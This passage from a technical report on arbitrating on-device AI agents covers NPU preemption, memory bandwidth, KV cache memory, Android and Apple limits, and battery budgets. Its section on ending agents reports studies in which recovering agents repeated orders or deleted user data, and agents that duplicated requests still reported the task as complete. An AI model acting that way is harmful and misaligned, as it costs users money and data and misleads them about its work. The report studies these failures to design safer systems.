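2. If a reactive request arrives while proactive work is running, the current kernel finishes. Kernels that read prompts take less than 100 milliseconds each.
3. The scheduler notes how far the interrupted task had got: the layer of the model it had reached, its partial KV cache, the output of its last kernel and the kernels still to run. The processors share one main memory, so this data is already in the right place and the scheduler copies nothing.
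4. The reactive request runs, and the scheduler fills any spare capacity with proactive kernels.
5. When the processors have finished reading the reactive prompt, interrupted tasks resume. Those that have waited longer than a set limit go first, followed by those with the least reading left.

Without the saved state, a mail-sorting agent interrupted after 6,000 tokens would need another 7.5 seconds to reprocess them. The batching method that most cloud servers use admits new requests only between passes through the model, so the user's question could still have to wait behind a long prompt.

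Step 4 works because the chip's arithmetic units are partly idle while the model writes. Wei and colleagues found that adding more writing tasks to the same pass hardly changed how long it took, whereas adding a reading task slowed the writing badly. During the 3 seconds in which the phone writes the coffee-machine answer, the mail sorter could therefore write about 60 tokens of a reply with little delay to the user's answer. It should not start reading a new thread on the same processor, but it could on the other one.

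Before running kernels on both processors at once, the scheduler estimates the memory pressure:

pressure = total bandwidth that the running kernels use ÷ peak bandwidth of the memory

Below 0.4, it runs kernels side by side freely. Between 0.4 and 0.7, it pairs them selectively, according to how heavily each uses memory. At 0.7 or above, it runs them one after another, with reactive kernels first.

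The example phone needs about 40 GB a second of memory bandwidth to write 20 tokens a second. For the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* gives a theoretical peak of 68 GB a second, so one agent writing an answer produces a pressure of 0.59. A second agent writing separately on the other processor would raise it to 1.18, so the two would have to take turns or share a pass. Reading uses far less bandwidth, because one fetch of the parameters serves a whole chunk of the prompt. With chunks of 512 tokens, reading a thread alongside the answer would add about 3 GB a second and bring the pressure to 0.63, which is low enough to run both at once.

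Wei and colleagues' published algorithm checks pressure before priority, so even a reactive kernel waits if launching it would push the pressure over the limit. The wait is brief because the running kernels are short.

The rule against starvation has a fairly small effect on the user. When a proactive task exceeds a certain age, the scheduler processes the task's prompt on the graphics processor and leaves the user's prompt on the NPU. The user's request keeps running but loses any speedup it was getting from the graphics processor. On a phone with no second processor to spare, the overdue task would have to take some of the user's NPU time.

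### What the Agent.xpu results mean

Wei and colleagues tested Agent.xpu with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a small desktop computer with an Intel Core Ultra 5 125H chip and 32 GB of memory. The proactive tasks included summarising news articles and drafting replies to group chats, and the reactive ones included conversations and questions about documents. They compared it with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, which ran on the CPU and treated every request alike.

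Reactive latency, measured as the time to the first token of the answer divided by the length of the prompt, was on average 4.6 times lower with Agent.xpu. In separate tests with no reactive requests, Agent.xpu handled 1.6 to 6.8 times as many proactive requests at similar latency. When both kinds of work ran together, the faster answers reduced proactive throughput, which Wei and colleagues name as the next thing to improve.

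The 4.6 figure also combines the effects of scheduling and hardware. Agent.xpu used the NPU and the graphics processor while the baseline, llama.cpp, used the CPU, so some of the gain probably comes from the hardware. Better evidence for the scheduling itself is that reactive latency stayed constant under Agent.xpu as proactive requests became more frequent, but got worse under llama.cpp.

The design assumes that the device has enough memory for all the work. It also assumes that every priority label is correct, because the labels are the scheduler's only indication of whether someone is waiting.

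### Preempting other accelerators

Agent.xpu reorganises how a language model runs and is built for one family of Intel chips. *XSched* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general method and reports tests on ten accelerators from several makers, including graphics processors and NPUs but no phone NPUs.

An operating system can interrupt a CPU at almost any moment. It controls an accelerator less directly, by sending commands to a queue that the accelerator usually works through in order of arrival. XSched holds each task's commands in a separate software queue and passes them on a few at a time, so it can pause a task by holding back the rest. How quickly the task stops depends on what the chip supports:

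| Level | What XSched can stop | What the chip needs | Delay in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands it has not yet sent to the chip | Nothing special | About 4 ms |
| 2 | Also commands that the chip has received but not started | A suitable controller, or programmable commands | About 0.5 ms |
| 3 | Also the command that is running | A way to interrupt it | 0.03 ms |

In this test, each command took half a millisecond, and up to eight were waiting on the chip. The level 3 figure comes from a data-centre graphics processor.

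Level 1 would be faster if commands were sent one at a time, but the chip would sit idle between them. Shen and colleagues found that sending one command at a time slowed tasks by 8% to 151%. With 2 to 16 commands on the chip, the level 1 overhead was below 3.4%.

The higher levels depend on the chipmaker. Intel released firmware that made level 2 possible on its NPU seven months after the product went on sale, and Shen and colleagues still had to modify the driver. Some NPUs accept a whole model as one command. Levels 1 and 2 can't stop that command partway, so developers have to divide the model into smaller commands. XSched works only if programs send their commands through it, so an operating system would have to block direct access to the chip.

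When two tasks competed for one accelerator under the chips' own schedulers, the urgent task's 99th-percentile latency was 1.6 to 2.2 times what it was when the task ran alone. XSched reduced this to 1.02 to 1.30 times. Most of these tests used image-recognition models, whose commands are short and predictable. A language model processing a long prompt is a harder case unless the work is already split into small pieces.

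A test that imitated a video call shows where strict priority fails even when preemption works well. One program blurred the background of a video at 25 frames a second while another transcribed speech in 3-second sections, both on the same Intel NPU. Each section took about 0.8 seconds to transcribe. Under the NPU's normal first-come, first-served order, the video froze while the transcription ran, and the 99th-percentile gap between frames reached 880 milliseconds, 20 times its usual length.

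Shen and colleagues first gave the video strict priority. The frame rate recovered, but the transcription took longer than 3 seconds per section and lost some of the text. They then set priorities by how long each task could wait and still meet its deadline. After that, no text was missing, and the 99th-percentile gap between frames was 95 milliseconds. At 25 frames a second, a new frame is due every 40 milliseconds, so the video would still stutter now and then.

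The labels "reactive" and "proactive" are therefore too coarse for work that recurs on a schedule. A health monitor that analyses sound every few seconds could lose whole sections of audio, as the transcription did. The arbiter needs a deadline for each piece of such work, or at least a limit on how old its input can get before the result is useless.

### Background work that can't stop just anywhere

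Some agents also train on the device, learning from the user's corrections and from failed attempts without sending private data elsewhere. *LOCAL*, a system by Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), runs this training on the same graphics processor that answers the user. The processor also grades earlier answers to provide feedback for training, and prepares caches for later requests.

Training updates a small add-on to the model called an adapter. Interrupting an update could leave the adapter half changed, so the training task checks for a waiting user only at safe points between the phases of a training step. Until the new adapter is complete, the user's requests continue to use the old one. The scheduler starts a piece of background work only if it fits in free memory while leaving a reserve for the user, and only if its longest uninterruptible stretch fits within the expected idle time.

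Liu and colleagues compared three policies on simulated customer-service tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter model on a desktop graphics card with 24 GB of memory:

| Policy | 95th-percentile wait for the user | 99th-percentile wait | Adapter updates completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User first | 1.4 s | 1.8 s | 34 |
| Round robin between types of work | 1.5 s | 3.6 s | 21 |
| First come, first served | 4.4 s | 5.9 s | Not stated |

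In their tests, interrupting training cut the 95th-percentile wait from 4.1 to 2.7 seconds but slowed training from 347 to 272 steps an hour, a loss of 21.6%. With no background work, the wait was about 2 milliseconds.

On the same workload, the user-first wait was 1.4 seconds in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second, so the small gap between user-first and round robin at the 95th percentile means little, though the difference at the 99th is probably real. Even under a user-first rule, a user can wait more than a second if the pieces of background work are long. In the first experiment, grading caused 69% of the remaining wait and training 19%, so dividing the grading into shorter pieces would probably help more than further work on training.

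Some background work speeds up the user's later requests. Liu and colleagues used 5.2 seconds of processing time over a whole run to read context that another agent was likely to need next, and the average time to the first token fell from 0.71 to 0.44 seconds. An arbiter that minimised background work would miss gains like this.

The experiments needed 21.6 to 23.5 GB of graphics memory, so a current phone couldn't run the system as tested. The safe stopping points should carry over to smaller devices better than the measured times do.

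### What background agents give up

Making work interruptible slows it slightly even when nothing interrupts it. In *EdgePace*, Mei, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this slowdown for a scheduler that protects camera processing and other urgent tasks from a language model on the same device. On a small NVIDIA computer built for robots, allowing interruptions only between the model's layers left an average of 44 milliseconds between stopping points. Allowing them within layers cut this to 2.3 milliseconds. On a OnePlus 13 phone, dividing the work more finely lengthened a test request from 8.07 to 8.43 seconds, or 4.5%.

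Agent.xpu's limit of 100 milliseconds is short enough for a person waiting for an answer. A camera that produces 30 frames a second needs the finer division, because it leaves only 33 milliseconds per frame. On the example phone, a 4.5% overhead would lengthen the 10-second background prompt by less than half a second, which seems worth accepting to remove a wait of up to 10 seconds.

Background agents lose much more time to the user's tasks themselves. If the user asks a question every minute and each answer takes 5 seconds, background agents lose about 8% of the NPU's time. An agent that operates apps for the user takes far more. In the main test by Chen and colleagues, on a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone with a 4-billion-parameter model, each step based on a text description of the screen took 1.38 seconds. At that speed, a 20-step task occupies the NPU for about 28 seconds, and other agents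 can use it only while the task waits for apps to respond.

Those pauses are worth using if the background work can stop quickly. If each step takes 100 milliseconds, the user would hardly notice the delay. If the background work runs in 10-second blocks, the arbiter should leave the NPU idle until the task is finished.

Delayed background work can also lose its value. In one of the EdgePace tests, first-come, first-served scheduling kept missed camera deadlines to 3.6%, but the language model generated only 1.6 tokens a second. It needed 2.5 for its answers to arrive while the camera images were still relevant, so every answer came too late. EdgePace therefore lets the model continue when any further delay would make its answer too late, even if a camera deadline is at risk. A drafted reply could likewise arrive after the user has already written one, and the phone would then have done better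 not to start it.

Finishing each task sooner leaves more processor time for the user and the other agents. Tandem reuses more of the text that successive prompts have in common, and drafts several tokens at a time for the model to check together. These changes cut the time per text step from 1.96 seconds with llama.cpp to 1.38 seconds on the same NPU.

The saving was even larger when the agent worked from screenshots. Chen and colleagues reduced each screenshot from 1,127 tokens to 256, and the time per step fell from 5.35 to 2.45 seconds. Over 20 steps, this frees almost a minute of NPU time. The agent chose the correct action in 56.3% of 510 recorded steps with the detailed screenshots and 56.5% with the reduced ones. However, 56% is low for an agent that acts on its own, and a better agent might make more use of the extra detail.

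### Memory bandwidth

Preemption controls which task uses a processor, but tasks on different processors can still slow each other down because they share memory. In another XSched test, an urgent task ran on the NPU while background tasks used both the NPU and the graphics processor. Scheduling only the NPU left the urgent task's 99th-percentile latency at 1.55 to 1.67 times what it was when the task ran alone. Letting the urgent task pause background work on both processors reduced this to 1.09 to 1.18 times. A separate scheduler for each processor would therefore leave much of the delay in place.

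Ordinary apps on the CPU can slow down too, even when the CPU has time to spare. Mei and colleagues processed four camera streams on the robotics computer alongside two artificial background loads. Heavy arithmetic on the graphics processor had almost no effect on camera processing, but heavy memory traffic lengthened the 95th-percentile processing time by about half, and 73% of frames missed their deadline.

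EdgePace had a similar effect with a real model on a phone, the OnePlus 13. A 1.5-billion-parameter model on the NPU received a request every 1.6 seconds while the CPU processed four high-definition video streams at 30 frames a second. Without any control, 66.8% of the frames missed their deadline. EdgePace reduced this to 5.8%, and the model kept 90.4% of its token throughput.

At each stopping point, EdgePace checks whether a deadline is at risk. If one is, it holds back the next piece of the model's work and checks again every millisecond. It judges the risk from the time left before the deadline and from CPU counters that record how often the urgent task fetches data from main memory and how long it stalls while waiting.

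Total bandwidth was a poor predictor of missed deadlines. On the robotics computer, an alarm set at 28 GB a second caught only 45% of them, and 94% of its warnings were false. Averages over intervals such as 20 milliseconds hide short bursts of traffic. EdgePace's counters caught 84% of the missed deadlines, with about 9% false warnings.

Agent.xpu's pressure formula adds up only the predicted traffic of the model's own kernels, so it leaves out what a camera app is doing on the CPU. The formula should still help decide whether two agents can write at the same time, but an arbiter also needs measurements from the app on the screen to protect it.

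Four video streams are a much heavier load than most people put on a phone. The result also varied with the model. When a 2-billion-parameter model that can read images received a request every 5 seconds, only 6.2% of frames missed their deadline without control and 3.2% missed it with EdgePace.

### Agents and the app on the screen

Tandem's measurements come closer to everyday use. Chen and colleagues repeated a recorded series of agent requests on the phone's NPU while different apps were open:

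| App on the screen | Time per step, llama.cpp | Time per step, Tandem | Slowdown, llama.cpp / Tandem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home screen | 1.99 s | 1.44 s | – |
| Video playback | 2.03 s | 1.44 s | 1.9% / 0.4% |
| Scrolling feed | 2.09 s | 1.45 s | 5.3% / 1.1% |
| Camera preview | 2.41 s | 1.68 s | 21% / 17% |

The camera preview slows the agent because it continuously moves image data through memory. Video and scrolling barely slow the agent, which agrees with *EnerInfer*'s finding that only memory-intensive apps noticeably slow an on-device model.

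In the other direction, the agent did not disturb the scrolling feed. Between 0.01% and 0.07% of the feed's frames missed their deadline with the model running, compared with 0.06% without it. This measurement covers only the feed and does not show whether the camera preview dropped frames. Given the results on the OnePlus 13, the camera is the app most likely to be affected.

An NPU's memory traffic can make apps less responsive even when the model's own speed hardly changes, according to Cai and colleagues. As evidence they cite *Inference in the Shadows*, by Xin, Shi and colleagues, which presents Sereno, a system that makes a language model give up memory bandwidth to the app in use. An agent running at full speed may therefore still be slowing the user's app, so the arbiter has to measure the app's frames directly and pause the agent when too many are late.

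Pausing the agent for the camera is usually the right choice, because the agent can finish an email summary later but the user can't recover a missed photograph. The decision is harder if the user has asked an agent to identify something through the camera. That request needs both the model and the preview, so stopping either one delays the answer.

### Heat

Heat from background work can slow the user's request even if the phone stops that work when the request arrives. Chen and colleagues ran agent requests back to back for ten minutes without cooling. The average step took 1.18 seconds in the first minute and 1.43 in the last, about 21% longer, because the phone slowed its processors to limit the temperature. The phone drew roughly 9 watts while the model was active.

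Most of the other speed measurements were made on this phone with a 15-watt electric cooler. Without the cooler, a phone that has been working for several minutes would be slower than those figures suggest, and a case or a warm room would slow it further.

If the example phone slowed by the same proportion, the coffee-machine answer would take about 6 seconds instead of 5. That extra second is far less than the 10-second wait that preemption removes, but no queueing rule can remove it once the phone is hot. To avoid it, the arbiter has to limit background work before the phone heats up, without knowing whether the user will ask for anything.

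## Memory: which models and agents stay loaded

A paused agent gives up the NPU but still occupies memory. How much it occupies depends mainly on the size of its KV cache:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

Each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which is why there is a 2. The layer splits each list among several heads, and the head size is how many numbers each head stores per list. Suppose the example phone's model has 28 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes 114,688 bytes, and 8,192 tokens take about 0.94 GB.

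The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a small model can have a large cache. *mzCache* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a 0.9 GB cache for Qwen3-0.6B with a context of about 8,000 tokens. EXAONE-4.0-1.2B has more than twice as many parameters but needs only 0.5 GB.

Two agents that share one 2 GB model and hold 8,192 tokens each use 3.88 GB in total, which just fits in the phone's 4 GB. If each agent loads its own 2 GB model, the first uses 2.94 GB and the second doesn't fit.

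The tasks in the shop are less of a problem. The email thread needs 1.38 GB and the coffee-machine question 0.19 GB, so the arbiter can pause the mail sorter and keep its whole cache. But longer tasks soon fill the space. The price watcher reaches 8,000 tokens if it keeps 200 tokens on each of forty hotels.

More memory would help, but phones are unlikely to gain much soon. The average phone had a record 8.4 GB in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025*. Since then, demand from AI data centres has pushed up memory prices. Rao (2026), in *Thanks, AI companies*, cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that memory made up 59% of the parts cost of phones under $400 in early 2026. Popal and Jeronimo (2026), in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, blamed a memory shortage for a forecast drop in shipments to 1.1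 billion. Gibson (2026), in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices*, reported that by October the shortage was also affecting the price and memory of flagship phones.

### When a third agent arrives

Suppose two agents already hold 8,192 tokens each and a third needs the same. The arbiter has six choices, with these approximate costs for one agent on the example phone:

| Choice | Delay | Energy | What the user may lose |
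|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or postpone the new agent | Until another agent finishes | None | A result that comes too late to be useful |
| Compress a cache to 4 bits per number | Little, if the model can use the compressed cache directly | Little | Some accuracy |
| Replace a context with a 200-token summary | 10 s to write the summary | 58 J | Details missing from the summary |
| Move a cache to storage | 0.2 to 0.5 s to read it back | Up to about 10 J to read it back | Nothing |
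| Discard a cache and recompute it later | 10 s | 107 J | Nothing, if the phone keeps the text |
| End an agent | 10 s if it restarts from saved text, otherwise the whole task so far | 107 J or more | Unfinished work, and possibly the record of what the agent has already done |

The energy figures for summarising and recomputing use the per-token rates that Cai and colleagues measured. The storage figures assume that the phone reads 2 to 4.2 GB a second and draws at most 19 watts, the peak that Yu and colleagues recorded during a restoration.

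Android's AICore service, which runs Google's models for other apps, already refuses some requests. According to Google's *AICore Developer Preview program*, a "BUSY" error on a first request probably means that another large model is in use. Apps can also get this error by exceeding AICore's request quotas.

Compressing caches lets more agents stay loaded. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, stored caches at 4 bits per number on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. Including the extra data needed to decode them, the compressed caches took up 28% of their original size. On the example phone, compressing one of the three caches this way leaves a total of 2.14 GB, slightly more than the 2 GB available, but compressing two is enough. If the arbiter compressed every cache, seven would fit.

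Compressing the cache seems to reduce quality only slightly. Shkolnikov found that perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by about 3% for two models and didn't measurably worsen for a third. But perplexity doesn't measure how often a mail sorter would misread an amount or a name, so the arbiter should probably compress the photo indexer's cache first.

Summarising takes about as long as recomputing, because the model writes so slowly, but the saving lasts. Repeated summaries lose more information each time. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by extracting the key findings from each step separately. The price watcher could keep each hotel's name, price and cancellation terms, and drop the rest of the page.

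### Moving a cache to storage

The half-second in the table applies to software designed for the job. Phones' ordinary memory management is much slower because it fetches small pieces of data only when the model needs them. On a Galaxy S25+, Yu and colleagues found that pushing a model and its cache out of memory raised the wait for the first word from 0.8 to 16 seconds.

Android usually compresses inactive data within main memory, in an area called zRAM. This works badly for KV caches because general compression methods rely on repeated patterns of bytes, which caches rarely contain. The methods Yu and colleagues tested saved only 0.2% to 9.3% of the memory, so the system eventually killed the process.

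Yu and colleagues' system, mzCache, frees only as much memory as the phone needs. It removes the model's last layers first and keeps the early ones, which the next request will use first. Some of the removed cache stays in memory at 8 bits per number, and the rest goes to storage. When a request arrives, the graphics processor starts on the layers that were kept while the CPU restores the others from memory and storage at once. The first word came 2.1 to 5.5 times sooner than with a simpler system that reloaded everything from storage before starting. Peak power was higher, at 19.2 watts instead of 14.6, but total energy use was lower because the work finished sooner.

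Yu and colleagues also switched between a language model and popular apps, including games, video and the camera, for about 45 minutes. Android's own memory management killed the model's process in all ten rounds. When mzCache released about 25% of the model's memory at each warning, the process survived every round, but when it released only 15%, the system still killed the process in four rounds. The arbiter therefore has to release memory early and in large amounts. The study tested only one model with one context, so it did not determine which of several agents should lose memory first.

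### Recomputing, and why it adds up

Discarding a cache once wastes little energy, since the 107 joules are less than 0.2% of the example phone's battery. *LLM as a System Service on Mobile Devices* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that recomputing a 7-billion-parameter model's context on a Xiaomi 14 took 22.9 seconds and 94.6 joules, about as much energy as watching a minute of YouTube.

An agent needs almost its whole context again at every step. *TripleKV* (2026), a paper on server memory, cites measurements in which 84.6% to 99.5% of agents' input was already in the cache when there was enough room. If three agents take turns but memory holds only two of their caches, an arbiter that always discards the cache that has been idle longest will discard the one it needs next. Each agent then rereads its context at every step. Over 20 steps, this takes each agent more than three minutes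 and uses about 3% of the battery. Pausing one agent until another finishes would be better.

Saving agents' caches to disk makes it practical for them to take turns in memory. On Shkolnikov's laptop, a 12-billion-parameter model took 15.7 seconds to recompute the cache for 4,096 tokens and 0.6 seconds to reload it from disk. The laptop can reload one agent's cache while another agent is generating text, which hides most of the delay. *TripleKV* predicts when an agent's tool will finish and starts loading the agent's cache beforehand. A phone could similarly restore the price watcher's cache while a shop's page loads.

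### Why ending an agent can do harm

When Android kills an ordinary app, the user may lose their place in an article or some progress in a game. If it kills an agent that has ordered a coffee machine but not yet recorded the order, the agent may order a second one when it restarts.

Agents often handle such interruptions badly. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined runs in simulated apps where an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of the agents' attempts to recover caused harm (range 15.6% to 34.4%). In the sample, two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and the rest deleted the user's data or took a new, wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the harm had been repaired by the end of the run.

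These failures came from errors in the agents' own code, and the agents still had their earlier context. If the system killed an agent without saving its context, the agent would have even less information about what it had done and might do worse.

The riskiest moment is after the agent sends a request and before the reply arrives. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. When a request timed out but was still being processed, the strongest models checked, found nothing and sent it again, which produced a duplicate in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

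Services can prevent many duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a label that makes them carry out a request only once however often it arrives. When every service in Li's test accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Trofimov and Novikov found no benefit in a pilot of 17 cases, because their model gave the repeated action a new key. The pilot is small, but the single 20-billion-parameter model it ran locally is closer to what a phone can run than Li's strongest models. The operating system should therefore store the key rather than rely on the agent to remember it.

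An arbiter can reduce the risk further by ending an agent only between actions, after saving its text and a list of completed actions. At four characters per token, the text of an 8,192-token context takes about 33 KB, compared with 0.94 GB for the cache. Saving the text won't undo an order that has already reached a shop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews recovery systems for agents, and none of them removes the need to check what outside services have already done.

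The photo indexer is usually the safest agent to end because it loses at most one picture's work, or 2.5 seconds. Android's low-memory killer, which ends processes when memory runs out, doesn't account for the work needed to restart them. *AppFlow* (2026) describes how this can make a phone repeatedly kill and restart the same apps.

### Android 17's limits for each app

Android 17 limits how much memory each app can use, starting with Google's Pixel phones. In August 2026, Google announced in Android Developers' *Preparing your app for broader memory limits* that more manufacturers would adopt the limits over the following year, on devices with 4 GB to 16 GB or more. Android Open Source Project's *Memory Limiter* gives the standard values:

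| Phone's memory | Limit for a visible app | Limit for a background app |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 2 GiB | 1 GiB |
| 6 GB | 4 GiB | 2 GiB |
| 8 GB | 5 GiB | 3 GiB |
| 12 GB | 8 GiB | 4 GiB |
| 16 GB | 10 GiB | 5 GiB |

When an app exceeds its limit, the system first slows it down, discards data that the system can reread from storage, and compresses inactive data into zRAM. The data moved to zRAM has a separate cap, equal to the background limit. If the app reaches this cap and keeps requesting memory, the system terminates it. The limits also apply to preinstalled apps, and manufacturers can't exempt particular apps, but core system processes are exempt.

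Google's reason for the limits also applies to agents. The low-memory killer spares apps doing important background work. Yuan, Pai and Lam (2026) explain in *Prioritizing Memory Efficiency* that if one of these apps keeps growing, the system may have to kill dozens of smaller apps instead.

The limits fit agents imperfectly, though, because they depend on whether an app is visible. An agent working in the background gets the lower limit even if the user is waiting for its answer. Compression also slows the agent while freeing very little memory, since KV caches barely shrink in zRAM.

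The limits also don't cap the total memory that agents use. On an 8 GB phone, an agent with its own 2 GB model and a 0.94 GB cache stays within the 3 GiB background limit, but three such agents would need 8.8 GB, more than the whole phone has. The arbiter still needs a total budget for agents and an order in which they give up memory.

The limits' effect on private models depends partly on how developers load them. According to Android Developers' *About memory management*, the figure Google tracks excludes file-backed data and memory private to the graphics processor. A model's weights could therefore go largely uncounted if they are loaded in either of these ways, while a cache in ordinary memory counts in full.

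From February 2027, apps on Google Play must meet separate memory thresholds, and those that don't may become less visible in the store or face publishing restrictions (Pottamsetty, 2026, *Elevating app quality*). Android Authority noted that it was unclear how these rules would apply to apps that run AI models locally.

### One shared model or several private ones

Four agents that each load their own 2 GB model need 8 GB of memory before they process any tokens, or 2 GB if they share one model. In 2024, Yin and colleagues proposed that the operating system should offer one language model to all apps, as it does with location data, and cited AICore as an early example.

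A shared model can take up memory even when no agent is using it. Yu and colleagues report that AICore locks its model's weights in memory to keep them ready, which leaves less room for other apps. The lock doesn't protect the agents' caches. On a phone with one rarely used agent, loading a model on demand may be better.

But loading takes time. Yin and colleagues needed 4.76 seconds to load a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 2 GB model would take about two and a half seconds. In *EdgeFlow*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model took 9.1 seconds to produce its first word from a cold start, even after they had optimised the existing software. Getting this below 7 seconds, roughly when users lose patience, meant keeping 4 GB permanently in memory, a quarter of the test phone's total. Their own system stores less important parameters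 with fewer bits, so the phone has less to read, and it started 1.55 times as fast.

The main arguments for private models are quality and control. The price watcher's maker could train a small model on product pages so that it reads them better than a general model does. The maker could also test one version thoroughly and keep it, whereas an update to a shared model might change the agent's behaviour even if the agent itself stayed the same. But users have to download each private model, and *Mobile AI is different* warns that few will download a large one.

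Google lets apps choose among several of its models without a download. But two agents that choose different models no longer share one, which weakens the argument that shared models save memory. Adapters, the small add-ons that Liu and colleagues trained, are a better compromise where they work well enough, since agents can specialise while sharing most of the weights.

Agents can share a model without sharing caches, and those from different companies should keep their caches separate. Shkolnikov cites an attack on shared caches that recovered 99% of other users' prompts. Separate caches take more memory, but they keep the price watcher from learning what the mail sorter has read.

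On a phone with 8 or 12 GB of memory, a shared model is the sensible default because a second, private model uses memory that could hold two agents' caches. The arbiter could still allow one private model at a time when the user opens an agent that needs it. Agents' dependence on the platform is harder to fix, because the company that supplies the shared model also decides when it changes and how much each agent may use it, and may compete with those agents. Whether rivals have a right to run their own models is partly a legal question.

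## Battery and background time

Memory can be reused as soon as an agent releases it, but the energy an agent uses is gone until the next charge, so the arbiter has to plan battery use over a whole day, including the hours when nobody is looking at the phone.

### Turning a limit into a budget

Suppose the user allows agents a tenth of the battery each day. On the example phone this is 1.9 watt-hours, which would run a model that draws 4 watts for about 28 minutes:

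1.9 Wh ÷ 4 W = 0.475 hours ≈ 28 minutes

The arbiter might divide the budget like this:

| Agent | Daily budget | Time at 4 watts | What the budget pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail sorter | 0.6 Wh | 9 min | 11 threads of 12,000 tokens, each with a 100-token reply |
| Price watcher | 0.4 Wh | 6 min | 37 checks the size of the coffee-machine question |
| Photo indexer | 0.3 Wh | 4.5 min | 64 pictures |
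| Health monitor | 0.6 Wh | 9 min | An average of 25 milliwatts around the clock |

The last column uses the energy per token that Cai and colleagues measured. At those rates, the photo indexer draws about 6.7 watts while it works. The phone that Chen and colleagues tested drew roughly 9 watts, which would use up the whole budget in less than 13 minutes, so the arbiter should count energy rather than minutes.

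The budget is tight for some of these jobs. Indexing the photos at 64 a day would take eleven weeks. The health monitor can't run a language model continuously on 25 milliwatts, so it would need a much smaller sound detector that starts the model only when something seems wrong.

Suppose the price watcher checks six shops an hour from six in the morning and uses up its 0.4 watt-hours by noon. At 12:30, the user asks it about the coffee machine. Under a strict quota, the arbiter refuses, although the answer would use only about 0.06% of a full battery. The arbiter could let the price watcher borrow from the photo indexer's quota, but then the indexer would have less energy for its own work, and the price watcher would have no reason to slow down the next day.

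A better design would power the user's own requests from a separate reserve, so that only unprompted checks count against the agent's budget. The arbiter could also release the budget gradually. Spreading 0.4 watt-hours over 24 hours would allow about three checks every two hours.

Giving agents a fixed tenth of the battery also takes no account of how much charge is left. At 6:00 in the evening, the example phone has 3.8 watt-hours left, and the user needs the train ticket at 10:30. Suppose the rest of the phone draws half a watt on average. If the agents still have their full 1.9 watt-hours and now use it all, the phone dies at about 9:50, forty minutes before the user needs the ticket. If they could use only a tenth of the remaining charge, the phone would last until after midnight.

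### What Android and Apple enforce

Android's AICore already gives each app a longer-term battery quota, such as a daily one, in addition to the request quota behind some of its "BUSY" errors, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. The documentation doesn't give the size of either quota, so a developer can't work out in advance how many emails an agent could sort in a day.

AICore also accepts these requests only from the top foreground app. Running a foreground service, which lets a music player or navigation app keep working after the user switches apps, is not enough. In September 2025, Google attributed such refusals to a "current lack of background usage quota", which suggested that it might add a quota later. The newer documentation omits that explanation and lists a separate error for background requests, "BACKGROUND_USE_BLOCKED".

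In a talk by Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026), *Gemini Nano on device*, Gaymond, a product manager for Android AI at Google, described a more flexible system. He said that running the model nonstop would drain the battery fairly quickly, but that 10 or 20 uses a day were not a concern. He also said that AICore queues background requests behind those of the foreground app, and he described apps working through large batches overnight while the phone charges, which the published rule blocks.

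The rule covers only the models that Google provides through this interface. An agent that brings its own model falls under Android's general background restrictions instead. According to Android's documentation, the user can restrict an app, or the system can suggest doing so after detecting a problem. A restricted app still works when the user opens it, but it can't run scheduled jobs, use the network in the background or start a foreground service. Possible triggers for the suggestion include keeping the phone awake too long with the screen off, waking it too often and searching for its location too often in the background. Several of these count only while the phone is not charging. The list doesn't include NPU time, so an agent could use a lot of energy running its own model without setting off a trigger designed to detect that use.

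Android also puts an app on standby if the user has not opened it for some time and the phone is not charging. The app can then reach the network no more than once a day until the user returns to it or plugs in the phone. This limit suits a game the user has forgotten, but it would cut the price watcher's hourly checks to one a day, even though the price watcher is useful because the user doesn't have to open it. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that Android groups apps by how recently the user opened them, without considering what the user is doing.

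Apple allows apps to use its on-device model in the background but limits the rate of requests. An Apple engineer wrote in the forum thread *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework* that the limit applies when the device is on battery and the process is in the background. At Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, another engineer confirmed that background tasks can use the model but may hit the limit, particularly when the system is busy. The quality of the answers stays the same. According to an Apple engineer in *On Performance & Backgrounding*, the system manages requests based on conditions such as heat, and developers can't influence it or ask for an exception.

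The developer of an add-on for Apple's Safari browser found the limit stricter than this description suggests, reporting in *Overly strict foundation model rate limit when used in app extension* (2025) that they hit it after four requests sent 30 seconds apart. In a follow-up, the developer reported hitting it on mains power too, with waits of minutes before the model was available again. The requests came from people using the browser at that moment, so the limit was delaying reactive work. This is one developer's experience with a test version, and Apple may have changed the limit since.

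Something similar seems to have happened in August 2026 with a test version of iOS 27. In *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC*, a developer described an app that analysed photos as the user took them. After 12 to 18 photos, the system refused every further request from the camera view until the user restarted the app. An Apple employee guessed that the system was treating the analysis as background work. The problem disappeared when the developer showed the analysis in its own on-screen panel.

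### The case for a foreground-only rule

Google's rule has advantages. The operating system already tracks which app is on top, so it doesn't need an agent's forecast or a label marking work as urgent. The user can stop an app from using the model by leaving the app, and a faulty agent can't drain the battery through AICore overnight. Some apps evade background limits, but this rule has few exceptions for them to exploit.

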